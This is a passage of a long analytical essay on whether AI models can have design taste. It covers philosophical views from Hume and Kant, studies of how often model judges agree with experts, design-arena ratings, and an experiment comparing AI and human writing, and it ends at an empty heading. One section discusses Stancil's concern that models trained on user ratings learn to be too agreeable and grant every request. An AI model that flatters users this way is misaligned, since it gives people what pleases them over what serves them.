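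Software can verify that a change to a chip's design is correct, which it can't do for a home screen. Brockman says the team wrote its chip designs in a way that made this check possible. He is less confident about work that can't be checked this way. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes him on why AI writing still feels hollow: "The hard part is, how do you judge?" Companies such as Taste Labs are working on that problem, so taste may be a core skill only until they succeed.

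An essay in Huxiu gives a more lasting reason for doubt. It accepts that AI can learn to recognise an established style, but says that something really new has no existing standard to be judged by and is often unpopular at first. A reward model trained on past choices would tend to rate it poorly. Most people would too, and the few who back the right odd idea are hard to tell in advance from the many who back the wrong ones.

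Brockman has also argued that human attention, which is different from taste, is becoming the scarcest resource in work done with AI. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* summarises the 2026 talk in which he explained why, and in which he discussed what it might be like to run an organisation of 100,000 agents. If each agent brought its boss one decision a day, and each decision took a minute, she would need more than 200 eight-hour days to get through a single day's decisions. However good her taste, she would have to leave nearly all of them to the agents. Scarce attention is a reason to save human judgment for a few important choices, but also to hand over the rest before models are especially good at them.

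### Setting the aim and answering for the result

The usual reply is that even if models choose well, somebody has to tell them what to aim for and answer for what they do. Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers are all becoming directors, "the source of the inspiration, the vision, the judgment, the feedback". He counts accountability among the qualities that are unique to people and will stay with them. Huxiu's essay goes further, defining taste as both the ability to choose among options that would all work and the willingness to take responsibility for the choice.

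The part about aims is persuasive. In the example of the home screen, the best concept was the one that would earn the most, but only because the client wanted money. A client who cared most about whether people over eighty could use the app might want a different one of those concepts. A model can't work out which is best without some idea of whose wishes count. But a client can state an aim like this in one sentence without having much taste. Models can also suggest aims, and Shumer thinks there is a good chance that AI will have better ideas than people within a few years.

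Accountability is a weaker reason to think that AI makes human taste more valuable. A restaurant owner is responsible for food that she didn't cook and perhaps couldn't cook. That gives her a reason to hire a good chef, but it doesn't improve her palate. Similarly, a company may require a named person to approve every design and also expect that person to follow the model's advice. Someone would still have a job, but it wouldn't reward exceptional taste. Graham's version of the view, which is about deciding what to make, is therefore stronger than the Google engineer's, which is about deciding what to keep.

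### Why technology leaders like the idea

Many people suspect that technology leaders praise taste because it flatters them. "The taste thing works because it's nebulous, unassailable, and it feeds the ego," wrote Matt Slotnick, a co-founder of the software company Poggio. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* links the fashion for taste to executive authority, summarizing what "AI bros" see in taste as "the capacity to discern, and thus, to lead". Executives already spend their days approving and rejecting what other people make, so their role is the valuable one if choosing is the scarce skill.

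The idea also helps a company like OpenAI sell its products, because it can tell customers that the products will do most of the work and make the customers themselves more valuable. It's Her Factory quotes Sari Azout as an example. She calls AI "powerful but taste-blind" on the company blog of Sublime, her platform for collecting and curating ideas. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that executives were praising taste while using AI to cut staff.

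Technology companies didn't always talk this way. Asterisk's *Why We Like Things* recalls that Marissa Mayer, then an executive at Google, insisted on testing 41 shades of blue on users, whereas Tobi Lütke, a co-founder of the shopping-software company Shopify, now says he is comfortable with "unquantifiable things" such as taste and love. A model could learn from data to make choices like picking the blue that most users prefer, so anyone who wants to stay ahead of the models now has a reason to favor what can't be quantified.

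The scarcity argument could still be true even if the people making it profit from it. A stronger objection is that "taste" is vague. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the word for what recruiters need to build good research teams, which has little to do with look, sound or style. In *Taste is a proxy for science* (2026), emnudge notes that designers, product managers and chief executives all seem to have taste, while engineers need the word less because they can give reasons. If a leader's taste is whatever the leader chooses, nobody can check whether a model would have chosen better.

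Graham does set a standard of sorts, saying that taste requires being honest with yourself and getting past "I like what I like". Others on X doubted that the technology industry would meet any standard, and joked about its backpacks and Allbirds trainers. Graham replied that taste in clothing isn't important. But the jokes raise a fair question about who would benefit if taste became more valuable, because the people with the best taste may not be those whose job is to choose. Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, thinks that his neurodivergent way of doing things may be why AI can't easily replace him. He says he can't simply put that on his CV, whereas an executive doesn't have to, because the job already comes with the right to choose.

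## The view that a model cannot have taste

Human taste can keep its value only if there is some limit to how well models can choose. A few critics think the limit is permanent because a model can't have taste at all. Emily Oberg, who founded a fashion brand, wrote in September 2026 that AI "will never possess good taste the way that a human does". Other sceptics are more cautious, and some never quite say that a model can't have taste.

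### Whether taste needs experience

Oberg had tried AI at her own brand, Sporty & Rich, which photographs its clothes for its online shop twice a year. Each shoot costs more than $200,000. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Fashion Founder Emily Oberg Says She Tried Using AI for Photo Shoots* that the company used AI to generate the pictures for its last collection. Oberg found them flat and lifeless, with mediocre styling, and is going back to a full human team. She thinks even an AI with complete knowledge of style would lack something, because "the feeling will never be there".

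Oberg is giving up a possible saving of several hundred thousand dollars a year, so she presumably means it. Still, this was one brand and one collection, and she knew which pictures were AI-made. In a fairer test, stylists would see them mixed with photographs from earlier shoots and pick out the weak ones. Even if they picked the AI-made pictures, that would show only that those pictures were poor, not why. They might be flat because a model has no feelings, or because it learned from many flat catalogue photographs, in which case better training could fix the problem. Sporty & Rich itself grew out of a popular moodboard, a collection of images that convey a style, and Oberg's early followers presumably picked up her taste from those images without having lived her life.

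Ahmad Moussa writes that his sense of taste came from "doing, making, and simply existing", and that he can hardly put it into words. He compares his method to Marie Kondo's, the tidying expert who tells people to keep the belongings that bring them joy. He says that having to justify every step would probably stop him from making things. He suspects this is why he has struggled with AI agents in creative work, since an agent needs instructions and he likes to find out what he wants by making it.

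Despite the title of *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Moussa leaves open how an agent might acquire taste. He doubts that "skill files", written instructions for an agent to follow, would be enough. His trouble with instructions is a good reason to share that doubt, but it is a weaker argument against training on people's choices, because nobody has to explain those choices.

The writer Tasha Young thinks taste develops over countless hours of looking at things for pleasure and asking why they work, and that this is partly why it is uniquely human. People may well acquire taste this way, but in her account pleasure serves to keep them looking. A model doesn't need pleasure for that, because the training program will show it the next page anyway.

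A better version of the argument is that taste depends on what people learn from living with things. Anyone who has worn a scratchy wool jumper knows how it feels by lunchtime, whereas a model has only other people's reports. One reply is that people rely on reports too, and that a model has access to more of them than any designer could read. A 30-year-old architect can design a good care home by watching residents and listening to them, and a man can design dresses he will never wear.

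This reply works less well when nobody has recorded the experience. Suppose an app plays an animation each time someone pays a bill, which may be charming the first time and maddening by the two-hundredth. A designer who uses the app every day will notice this, but a rater who compares two screens for half a minute won't, so such preference data mostly records first impressions. An agent could open the app two hundred times and never get bored, so the information has to come from people. Developers could ask the same raters again after a month of using the app, which would be slow and expensive but would let the model learn from their experience without having it itself.

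### Whether taste is too personal to predict

Celine Nguyen's *Why We Like Things*, published in Asterisk in August 2026, opens with the opposing case. As a teenager, Nguyen scrolled through thousands of Swiss posters, Japanese fashion magazines and websites from Melbourne and Amsterdam. Later, when she needed a typeface for long texts, names like Sabon and Bembo came to mind. Colleagues and mentors also criticised her work. She likens this to the stages of a model's training, from the mass of examples to the human feedback, and asks what then distinguishes her from a model.

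Part of her answer is that people are selective. A legal settlement with authors in 2025 implies that Anthropic's models have "read" at least 482,460 books, while someone who finished two a week for sixty years would read 6,240. Yet Nguyen says that Claude Opus 4.8 hasn't written a short story she enjoys more than those of Lydia Davis or Jessi Jezewska Stevens. This is good evidence that people learn from far fewer examples, but weaker evidence about what a model might eventually learn by its less efficient method. Her standard is also very high, since most people with excellent taste in short stories couldn't write one as good as Davis's.

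The other part is private history, including experiences that nobody planning an efficient education would recommend. Nguyen always orders a cardamom pastry in cafés because a former girlfriend, who grew up speaking Swedish, used to bake them on Saturday mornings. When she began designing software, she kept looking at Belgian avant-garde fashion from the 1990s instead of screenshots of business software. She also mentions June Huh, who dropped out of high school to become a poet and later won the Fields Medal in mathematics, and whose collaborator admires his taste.

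If Nguyen is right about where taste comes from, a score for what most people like leaves out a great deal, though she doesn't discuss reward models or say that a model can't have taste. Suppose 60% of an app's users prefer dense screens and 40% prefer airy ones, and each user picks the favoured kind nine times out of ten. The dense screen will win 58% of all comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A reward model fitted to those votes with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the dense screen only about 0.32 higher, which looks like near-indifference, though none of the users is indifferent. If the model were fitted to each group separately, the gap would be about 2.2, in favour of dense screens for the first group and airy ones for the second.

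The best reply is to predict each person's choices separately. In this example, a model that always predicts the dense screen is right 58% of the time, and one that uses each user's group is right 90% of the time. Nest's exercise with ten mockups is a crude way to find out which group a user belongs to. With enough of Nguyen's café receipts, a program could predict the cardamom pastry too, even without any information about the Saturday mornings.

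Such a program would have learned Nguyen's taste without developing its own. A model does have a kind of history, since its training shaped what it tends to make, but developers chose most of that history. Nguyen quotes the artist and entrepreneur Charles Broskoski, who remembers how certain books led him to new subjects, which led him to more books. Each choice changed what he came across next. A model that learns from its own attempts does something slightly similar, though someone else chooses the tasks.

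In June, Huxiu published an essay that makes a more provocative version of the personal argument, that AI can learn good taste but will never learn bad taste. An image generator asked for a tasteful moodboard may produce an aluminium Rimowa suitcase, a book cover with the designer Dieter Rams's principles, a slender kettle and a withered branch. Each is a recognised sign of good taste, but together they are unsettling because they are too good. According to the essay, AI can learn any preference that people can justify by public standards, so only the preferences nobody can explain remain human.

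It is easy to give a machine an inexplicable preference. A random number could make it favor mustard yellow. The essay's case therefore depends on the private history behind a person's odd preference, which is Nguyen's point again. *Can you buy taste?*, an essay on Substack, takes nearly the opposite view. It defines taste as telling what works from what doesn't and knowing why, and points out that someone can copy a nice outfit without understanding it. A critic could reasonably argue that a model lacks taste because its choices have reasons behind them, or because they don't, but the two arguments contradict each other.

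Nguyen thinks taste is partly social. She discusses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who traced taste to social class, and the critic René Girard, who traced desire to imitation and envy. She finds both too cynical, but agrees that people refine their tastes by explaining them to one another. That makes taste harder to distinguish from what a model does, because much of this explaining happens in writing that models learn from.

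### Whether good design means saying no

In his essay about the iPhone, the blogger Benn Stancil asks whether AI can make something great. He doubts its restraint, but doesn't claim that a model can't tell good from bad. In the meeting where one engineer proposes two arrow keys, a materials engineer says the phone can be light or strong, but not both unless the company pays for much more research. Each compromise sounds sensible, and most people would agree to some of them, if only because they were tired.

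Suppose colleagues propose 200 harmful compromises over the life of a project. A designer with a 99% chance of rejecting each one has only a 13% chance of rejecting them all (0.99 to the power of 200). For a designer with a 99.9% chance of rejecting each one, the figure is 82%. The two designers would look almost identical in a test of twenty choices, but their products would probably turn out quite different.

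A model doesn't get tired, which might help it keep saying no, but Stancil is concerned that people dislike models that say no to them. Someone who asks for arrow keys will probably rate the answer higher if they get them than if they get a lecture on simplicity. If a developer trains on those ratings, the model will learn to add the keys. An app built this way could end up with a thousand buttons, and its users could all dislike it even though each was happy with the button they asked for.

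A footnote to the essay partly answers this. ChatGPT can probably work out which of its users are web designers, so OpenAI could ask them for their opinions more often and give those opinions more weight. That would help where designers know better, but they might enjoy being told yes as much as anyone. Having people rate the finished product instead of each request would help more. If the phone with one button is better, raters who use both phones should prefer it, and training would then reward the refusals that led to it.

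A designer has to know which requests to refuse, because refusing isn't in itself a sign of taste. Apple kept outside developers' apps off the first iPhone's home screen in 2007, then opened the App Store the following year, and few people now think the phone was better without it. A model could learn this judgment if someone collected the right examples. Stancil gives a good reason to expect companies to train models that are too agreeable, but it wouldn't apply to a company whose customers were willing to pay for a stricter one.

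### Hume's judges

These arguments all depend on the difference between knowing what people like and liking it oneself. The eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant disagreed about how much this difference matters.

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argues that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who notice small details, have practised, have compared many works and have put aside their prejudices. He is answering the view that beauty exists only in the mind of the person looking, which seems to make everyone's feelings equally right. Hume objects that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal, and he compares that ranking to calling a molehill as high as the peak of Tenerife.

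That is one reading of Hume's standard. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, notes that scholars disagree about what the standard is, and that Hume's essay also hints at a set of rules, an ideal spectator and the test of time. The test of time works for Homer, whom people still admired after two thousand years, but it doesn't help someone who needs a settings page within days.

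The other readings are fairly favorable to the idea that a model can have taste. Hume says the rules of composition are only "general observations, concerning what has been universally found to please". A reward model is a large collection of such observations, though it draws them from a narrower group of people than Hume had in mind. If the standard of taste is a verdict, a model can try to predict it. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgments of taste, from literary criticism to the ratings people give the models' answers. He thinks the idea that taste is the last thing unique to humans reflects anxiety among industry leaders.

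Hume illustrates good judgment with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it's good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A chemical sensor could have detected the leather and iron without enjoying the wine. Much of judging a web page also consists of detecting small faults. A model that detects a label two pixels out of line has found a real fault and can point it out to a designer who missed it.

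But the sensor couldn't have detected that the wine was good. For Hume, the leather and the iron were in the cask, while the goodness depended on how people responded. A model that predicts the judges' verdict is like someone who forecasts a jury's decision and may be right every time, but has no vote. If the judges change their minds after a second look, which Hume recommends, the forecast was wrong and the new verdict stands. On Hume's view, then, a model could be as accurate about good taste as anybody, but people would still set the standard.

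### Kant's dish

In the part of *The Critique of Judgement* where he defends judgments of taste, Kant says that someone who calls a thing beautiful must feel the pleasure directly. If a friend lists the ingredients of a dish and points out that you like every one of them, you still have to taste it yourself. If a hundred people praise a poem, you may wonder whether you've missed something, but their praise can't make you find it beautiful. Kant also says that a judgment of taste doesn't rest on collecting votes, whereas a reward model's scores do.

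Kant's example of the tulips fits reward models especially well. Someone who looks at a tulip and finds it beautiful is making a judgment of taste. "All tulips are beautiful" generalises from many such judgments, so Kant calls it a logical judgment. A reward model generalises in the same way when it gives a page a high score, since the score means that pages with these features tend to please people. The model's scores could all be correct even if it had never found anything beautiful.

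Kant thought taste needed examples more than any other faculty did, particularly examples of work that people had admired for a long time, so training on examples isn't what disqualifies a model from having taste. He wanted artists to learn from their predecessors how to judge for themselves, and he distinguished this from mere imitation.

By Kant's standard, however, a lot of professional design involves no taste. A designer who picks the shade of blue that users clicked on most is following other people's preferences. So, in a way, is a forty-year-old who designs a game for six-year-olds and chooses the colours they like over the ones she likes. Clients pay for both kinds of work and would usually say that it takes taste. If so, the plainer definition, telling better from worse and choosing accordingly, is closer to what people mean when they hire a designer, though Kant's is closer to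 what they mean when they talk about loving a building.

Nguyen prefers the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, which softens the contrast. On this reading, a person who judges something beautiful considers her own reaction alongside the reactions she imagines others having, and then tries to persuade them, because she can't prove that she is right. A model can do quite a lot of this, since it can estimate how other people will react and write a persuasive case for a layout. But unless it has feelings, it can't have the reaction that the person started with.

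### What evidence could refute

Oberg claimed that "AI could never achieve the results that my IRL team could" and that the feeling will never be there. These two claims are easy to confuse. Stylists could test the first by comparing AI pictures with her team's photographs without knowing which were which. If they liked the AI pictures just as much, the first claim would be wrong.

The test of a model's ability to judge design is how often its choices match those of experts. It shouldn't have to match them every time, because experts disagree. If two experienced designers pick the same page in 75% of comparisons, a model that agrees with each of them 75% of the time agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. Anyone who predicted that models would never satisfy experts would then have to explain what the model still lacked.

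A failed test wouldn't prove that models can never have taste, since the next model might pass. Su, who expects talk of taste to fade as talk of prompt engineering did, recalls a school project from the mid-1980s that extrapolated from the news reports of the day and concluded that humanity would run out of drinking water by 2000. People extrapolate in the same way when they infer from this year's flat AI pictures that AI pictures will always be flat. The warning against extrapolation applies equally to Edwin Chen's statement that models with taste are inevitable.

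No design test could refute the claim about feeling, just as none could refute Siegler's view that taste is a gut instinct. If a model's work satisfied every expert and every user for ten years, that would show only that people felt pleasure, not that the model felt anything. People go wrong when they switch between this claim and one about the quality of the work. A critic may say that AI has no taste because its pictures are lifeless and then, when the pictures improve, that it has no taste because it doesn't feel. Enthusiasts make the same mistake in reverse when they enjoy a song and conclude that the model that made it understands beauty.

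The claim about feeling can still matter to people, even though they can't test it. Nguyen learned about some of her favourite music from her girlfriend, and for months after they broke up, she still listened mostly to songs they had danced to together. The songs would have sounded the same if a program had recommended them, but she wouldn't have learned anything from them about someone she loved. Arendt thought that people discover who belongs together through shared tastes, and this works only if the other person really likes the thing. A company that orders a payroll form has much less reason to care whether the designer liked it.

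## Whether models' judgments of design match people's

A study of model judges needs to measure how often the model agrees with people and how often people agree with one another, because whether the first rate is good depends on the second.

### The limit set by human disagreement

Suppose that in every pair of pages, 75% of people prefer page A. Two people picked at random will both choose A 56.25% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) and both choose B 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so they agree 62.5% of the time. A model with no information about the person choosing does best by predicting A every time, which is right 75% of the time. To beat that, it would need information about each person, such as whether they like dense screens.

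A model that always picks the design most people prefer can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If researchers compare its picks with the majority's choice in each pair, instead of with individual choices, it scores 100%.

MagicPath reports that its Juice-1 judge agrees with expert designers 82% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often the designers agree with one another. If they agree 75% of the time, the best possible predictor of their individual choices would score between 75% and 85%, so 82% would be excellent, but if they agree 95% of the time, 82% would be mediocre.

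Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people tossing coins would agree half the time:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, the two random people above have a kappa of 0.25, and one person compared with the majority has a kappa of 0.5. In general, if the same share p of people prefers the more popular page in every pair, two people have a kappa of (2p - 1)² and one person has a kappa of 2p - 1 against the majority, so the second figure is the square root of the first. In practice, disagreement is usually concentrated in some pairs, which makes the second figure lower than that square root, though never lower than the first figure.

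### Judging interfaces

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes a system that has simulated users try out an interface, then recommends improvements to the user experience (UX). GPT-5.4 acted as judge, using screenshots, the user's task and a description of the user. It was too lenient, approving 43% of what the majority of human annotators rejected. An adjustment raised its agreement with the annotators from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5, which came out after the first experiments, reached 0.591.

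The human experts had an average kappa of 0.724 with one another. The researchers treat this as the ceiling and conclude that GPT-5.5 reaches 82% of it. That figure is probably a bit high, because they compared the model with the majority but the experts with each other. By the reasoning above, a typical expert's kappa against the majority would be somewhere between 0.72 and 0.85, so GPT-5.5 reaches between 69% and 82% of the human level. If chance agreement was about 50%, GPT-5.5 matched the majority in roughly 80% of cases and GPT-5.4 in roughly 74%, while a typical expert would match it in 86% to 93%.

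The newer model was still worse than an ordinary expert, but it closed a good part of the gap in one generation.

The Tencent Hunyuan Team reports much higher agreement in *ArtifactsBench* (2025), a collection of 1,825 requests for small interactive programs such as games, simulations and web apps. Software runs each program and takes screenshots before, during and after a scripted interaction. A model then judges each program using the screenshots, the code and a ten-item checklist, half on how the program looks and behaves and half on the code. In a check on 280 examples from six models, the judge agreed with human experts on up to 90.95% of pairs.

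This was an easier test, though, because much of it didn't depend on taste. Anyone can tell that a game that crashes is worse than one that runs. The models also differed a lot in ability, with average scores on the full set ranging from about 26 to 57, so many pairs may have had an obvious winner. The figure of "up to" 90.95% is also the best result, not the typical one.

The Tencent team also found its ranking of models 94.4% consistent with that of WebDev Arena, a site where the public votes on web pages made by AI. But a judge can rank models well while being fairly poor at judging single pages. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's in 60% of tasks, and a judge agrees with people 70% of the time, whichever page they prefer. The judge will prefer A's page in 54% of tasks (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Over 1,825 tasks, that lead is more than three standard errors from a tie, so the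 judge will almost certainly rank A first.

A judge like that is reliable enough for a company choosing which model to buy, but not for a designer choosing which of two home pages to publish.

*UXBench* (2026) shows where such rankings become unreliable. In this test, models critique the same web pages. The researchers have the pages repaired according to each critique, and an automated judge scores the results, on the theory that a good critique should lead to a better page. Six people with experience in UX or front-end design also rated the repaired pages, without knowing which model's critique had guided each repair. GPT-5.4 came first with both the people and the automated judge, but several models in the middle of the table ranked noticeably differently between the two.

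The automated judge sometimes scored repaired pages lower than people did, while GPT-5.4 in the simulated-user study was too lenient. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer can't correct them just by subtracting a few points from every score.

Still, the *UXBench* result is encouraging for Taylor's claim in one respect. The critiques had to be specific enough for somebody to act on, and people could tell pages repaired on good advice from those repaired on worse advice. Writing such critiques is closer to a senior designer's work than picking the nicer of two screenshots.

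### Finding the fault in a poster

An, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, tested a skill closer to that of the wine tasters in Hume's story, who could detect leather and iron in the cask. They took professional graphic designs and changed one to three things at random, such as a font, a colour or the position of an element. Some changes spoiled the design and others made no real difference. For example, enlarging a heading slightly often does no harm, but moving it to the left may unbalance the page.

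Human annotators, who had first gone through a tutorial with good and flawed examples, then said whether each design had a particular kind of flaw. The researchers took the majority's answer as correct. They covered twelve aspects of typography, layout, colour and graphics, including legibility and hierarchy (whether the most important thing looks the most important). The models had three tasks:

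- say whether the design had the flaw
- choose the faulty region from three candidates and "none"
- give the exact coordinates of the fault

An and colleagues found clear gaps between the models' answers and people's. Commercial models did better than open ones, but models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no clear advantage over those that don't. This is a bit surprising, since such reasoning had helped a great deal in mathematics. According to An and colleagues, the models tended to discuss principles such as balance in general terms without connecting them to specific parts of the design.

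The researchers then trained models on explanations that did make the connection, by giving the coordinates of the relevant region and saying why it mattered. The trained models improved on all three tasks. A stronger model wrote most of the labels for this training, guided by a few human examples and given the location of each change. An and colleagues say that knowing the location made its labels more reliable. This suggests that a model may be able to recognize a problem such as crowding, but needs to be told where to look.

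The models in this test are several generations old, and Anthropic has since greatly increased the size of the images its models can process. Repeating the test with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could well give different results.

### How design arenas turn votes into rankings

So far the models have been judging designs. The largest source of evidence on whether they can make designs that people like is design arenas, public sites where people see two AI-made designs for the same request and vote for one.

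DesignArena's *Methodology* describes how one of them works. A visitor types a request, and four randomly chosen models each produce a design. The visitor compares the first design with the second and the third with the fourth, without seeing the models' names. The visitor then compares the two winners, then the two losers, and a fifth comparison decides second and third place. All five votes count equally, whether or not the visitor has design training.

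The site then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, just as developers do when they train a reward model, except that here each score belongs to a whole model and not to a single page. DesignArena multiplies the base-10 logarithm of a model's strength by 400 to get its rating, so the chance that people prefer model A's design to model B's is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(RA - RB)/400))

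where RA and RB are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means that people should prefer A's design 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. A gap of 1 in the reward model's scores is the same as about 174 points here.

Ratings based on few votes are imprecise. DesignArena calls a model's rating preliminary until it has had about 200 comparisons. At 200, a model that wins half of them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, or nearly 50 rating points, which is enough to move it many places in a ranking where scores are close.

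The best-known leaderboard for web pages is WebDev, run by the company Arena. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, WebDev users ask for a website and vote for whichever of two anonymous models did the better job, so to score well a model must make applications that are appealing and work as the user intended. An attractive page with a broken button may lose to a plain one that works. The ratings therefore measure more than taste, and a vote doesn't show how much looks influenced it.

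Voters also have preferences unrelated to quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that when the company began converting some ordinary chats into comparisons, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. For its text, vision, search and document boards, Arena added terms to the rating formula that estimate each advantage, so that the models' ratings no longer include it.

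Hiding the names and the running totals matters too. *UI-Bench* (2025), a comparison of tools that build apps from a written request, cites a 2013 experiment in which a single early upvote raised a post's final score by about 25%. A public gallery of AI designs with visible like counts would be much worse evidence than an arena.

### The standings, and where Grok stands

Arena's WebDev board had 127 entries on 9 September 2026. The table shows the best entry from each of seven of the companies on the board, and how often the formula predicts people will prefer its pages to those of SpaceXAI's best model.

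| Company | Rank | Rating | Expected wins against SpaceXAI's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1796 | 73% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1764 | 69% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 1685 | 59% |
| Moonshot | 5 | 1674 | 57% |
| Meta | 8 | 1650 | 54% |
| SpaceXAI | 12 | 1624 | |
| Google | 19 | 1587 | 45% |

The top entry was probably GPT-6 Astra, which had joined four days earlier, and SpaceXAI's was probably Grok 4.6, which had joined in August. Given the margins of error, Grok could have ranked anywhere from 8th to 16th. It should still beat the leader in more than a quarter of comparisons, so a visitor who saw only one or two could easily conclude that Grok was the better designer.

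The order will have changed since, as Grok 4.7 joined the board on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 the next day and Gemini 4 Argon a week later. In late November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and had no version of Grok in the top 15. But Arena builds that index from signs such as whether an agent finished the job and whether users praised it or complained, so it is weak evidence of how anything looked.

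An older version of Grok did worse on DesignArena. The site's *Grok 4.3* page lists the model, released in April, as 69th on the overall board for agents, with a win rate of 42%.

Grok is much more competitive at making pictures. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* also ranks models by votes between pairs. At the end of September, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was first with 1195 points. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 was fourth with 1153, so people should prefer its picture to the leader's about 44% of the time. SpaceXAI's previous best image model, from May, had 1045.

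Musk said in October that Midjourney would make images for Grok Bot, but Midjourney's highest-ranked model had only 878 points on the same board. That model dates from April 2025, and Musk may well have had a newer one in mind.

The arenas are the best evidence that models are getting better at making things people like. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, from September 2023, has 776 points on the image board, so people should prefer the current leader's picture over DALL-E 3's 92% of the time. Models have also improved quickly at making web pages. Claude Fable 5 led the WebDev board on 19 June with 1654 points (Arena, 2026), a rating that would have put it eighth less than three months later. Ratings can drift a little as models join and leave, but not nearly enough to explain changes this large on the image board.

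What an arena can't show is how any of these models compares with a human designer, because no human designers take part.

### Experts and the public

The most informative recent comparison with human professionals is about writing, not design. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers trained in graduate creative writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old by now. Two groups of readers, 28 people with the same graduate training as the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public, then compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which.

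At first, the models had only instructions and a few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for 30 of the authors, each time continuing its training on one author's complete works.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Faithfulness to the style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
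| Faithfulness to the style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports the results for "instructions only" as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For trained readers judging quality, the ratio is 0.13, or nearly eight to one against AI. But this ratio is the AI passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's odds. Since one passage wins exactly when the other loses, the ratio is the square of the AI passage's odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time.

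Before fine-tuning, the trained readers and the public disagreed about which writing was better. A developer who collected the public's votes would have concluded that the models already wrote better than trained writers, while one who hired the trained readers would have concluded that the models still wrote much worse. A reward model trained on the public's votes would have learned to favour prose that the trained readers disliked.

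The trained readers also agreed with one another about quality more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after, compared with 0.08 and 0.12. With a kappa of 0.08, and chance agreement of about 50%, even a perfect model of public taste couldn't predict an individual reader's choice more than about 64% of the time. The general readers' votes weren't just noise, since they leaned clearly towards AI across thousands of comparisons, but one reader's vote was a very poor predictor of another's.

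The trained readers' higher agreement may reflect expertise, because they may have noticed real faults, such as clichés, that other people missed. But they had also been through similar programmes, where teachers and classmates presumably praised and criticised similar things, and people who learn the same conventions will agree more whether or not the conventions are good. Hume wanted judges who had put aside their prejudices, and a high kappa doesn't show that these readers had, because shared prejudices can also produce agreement.

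After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's passages, and the trained readers chose them over passages by their own peers. The fine-tuned model beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and how much an author had written made little difference. Fine-tuning the model and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of only $81 per author.

This is strong evidence that a model can produce work people prefer, including people with training. It is weaker evidence of taste, because people had already made many of the choices that require it. Every passage had to imitate an author whom critics and prize juries had singled out, and the researchers specified the content. The design equivalent would be to train a model on everything one admired studio had made and then ask for a poster in that studio's style. The result doesn't show whether the model could develop a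 style worth imitating or keep up the quality for a whole novel.

Nobody seems to have run an equally large experiment on interfaces, with professional designers competing and both experts and the public voting. *UI-Bench* has expert designers rate apps without knowing which tool made each one, partly because earlier research found only moderate agreement in how people judge the look of websites. The gap between experts and the public could be smaller for a settings menu than for literary fiction, since both groups want to find the right setting. It could also be larger, because experts notice problems that most users aren't aware of, even when those problems slow them down.

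### When people know that AI made it

Readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment weren't told which passages were AI-written, but the trained readers still gave lower ratings to those that seemed most like AI. The researchers ran every passage through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, and the higher its confidence that a passage was AI-written, the less the trained readers liked it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only 3% of their passages, and the effect largely disappeared. General readers had shown little of this effect even before fine-tuning.

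People can dislike AI work for its qualities without knowing that AI made it. To test the effect of believing that AI made a work, the psychologist Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings in a 2023 study, randomly labeling each one as made by a person or by AI. People rated the same paintings lower when they believed that AI had made them. The label affected how profound and valuable the paintings seemed more than how much people liked them or found them beautiful.

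That pattern makes sense if people care about what a painter was trying to express. It may not carry over to a payroll form, which people don't expect to express anything deep. But it means the label alone may have made Emily Oberg's AI photographs seem more lifeless to her. Someone who is excited about AI, as Musk plainly is, may instead enjoy a song more because they know a machine made it.

Arenas remove the AI label so that people judge only the work. This is fair to the models, but customers often know or guess that a company's illustrations are AI-made. A model that learned from blind votes could correctly predict what people like in an arena and still be wrong about how they will react to an advertising campaign.

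### Where model judges fail

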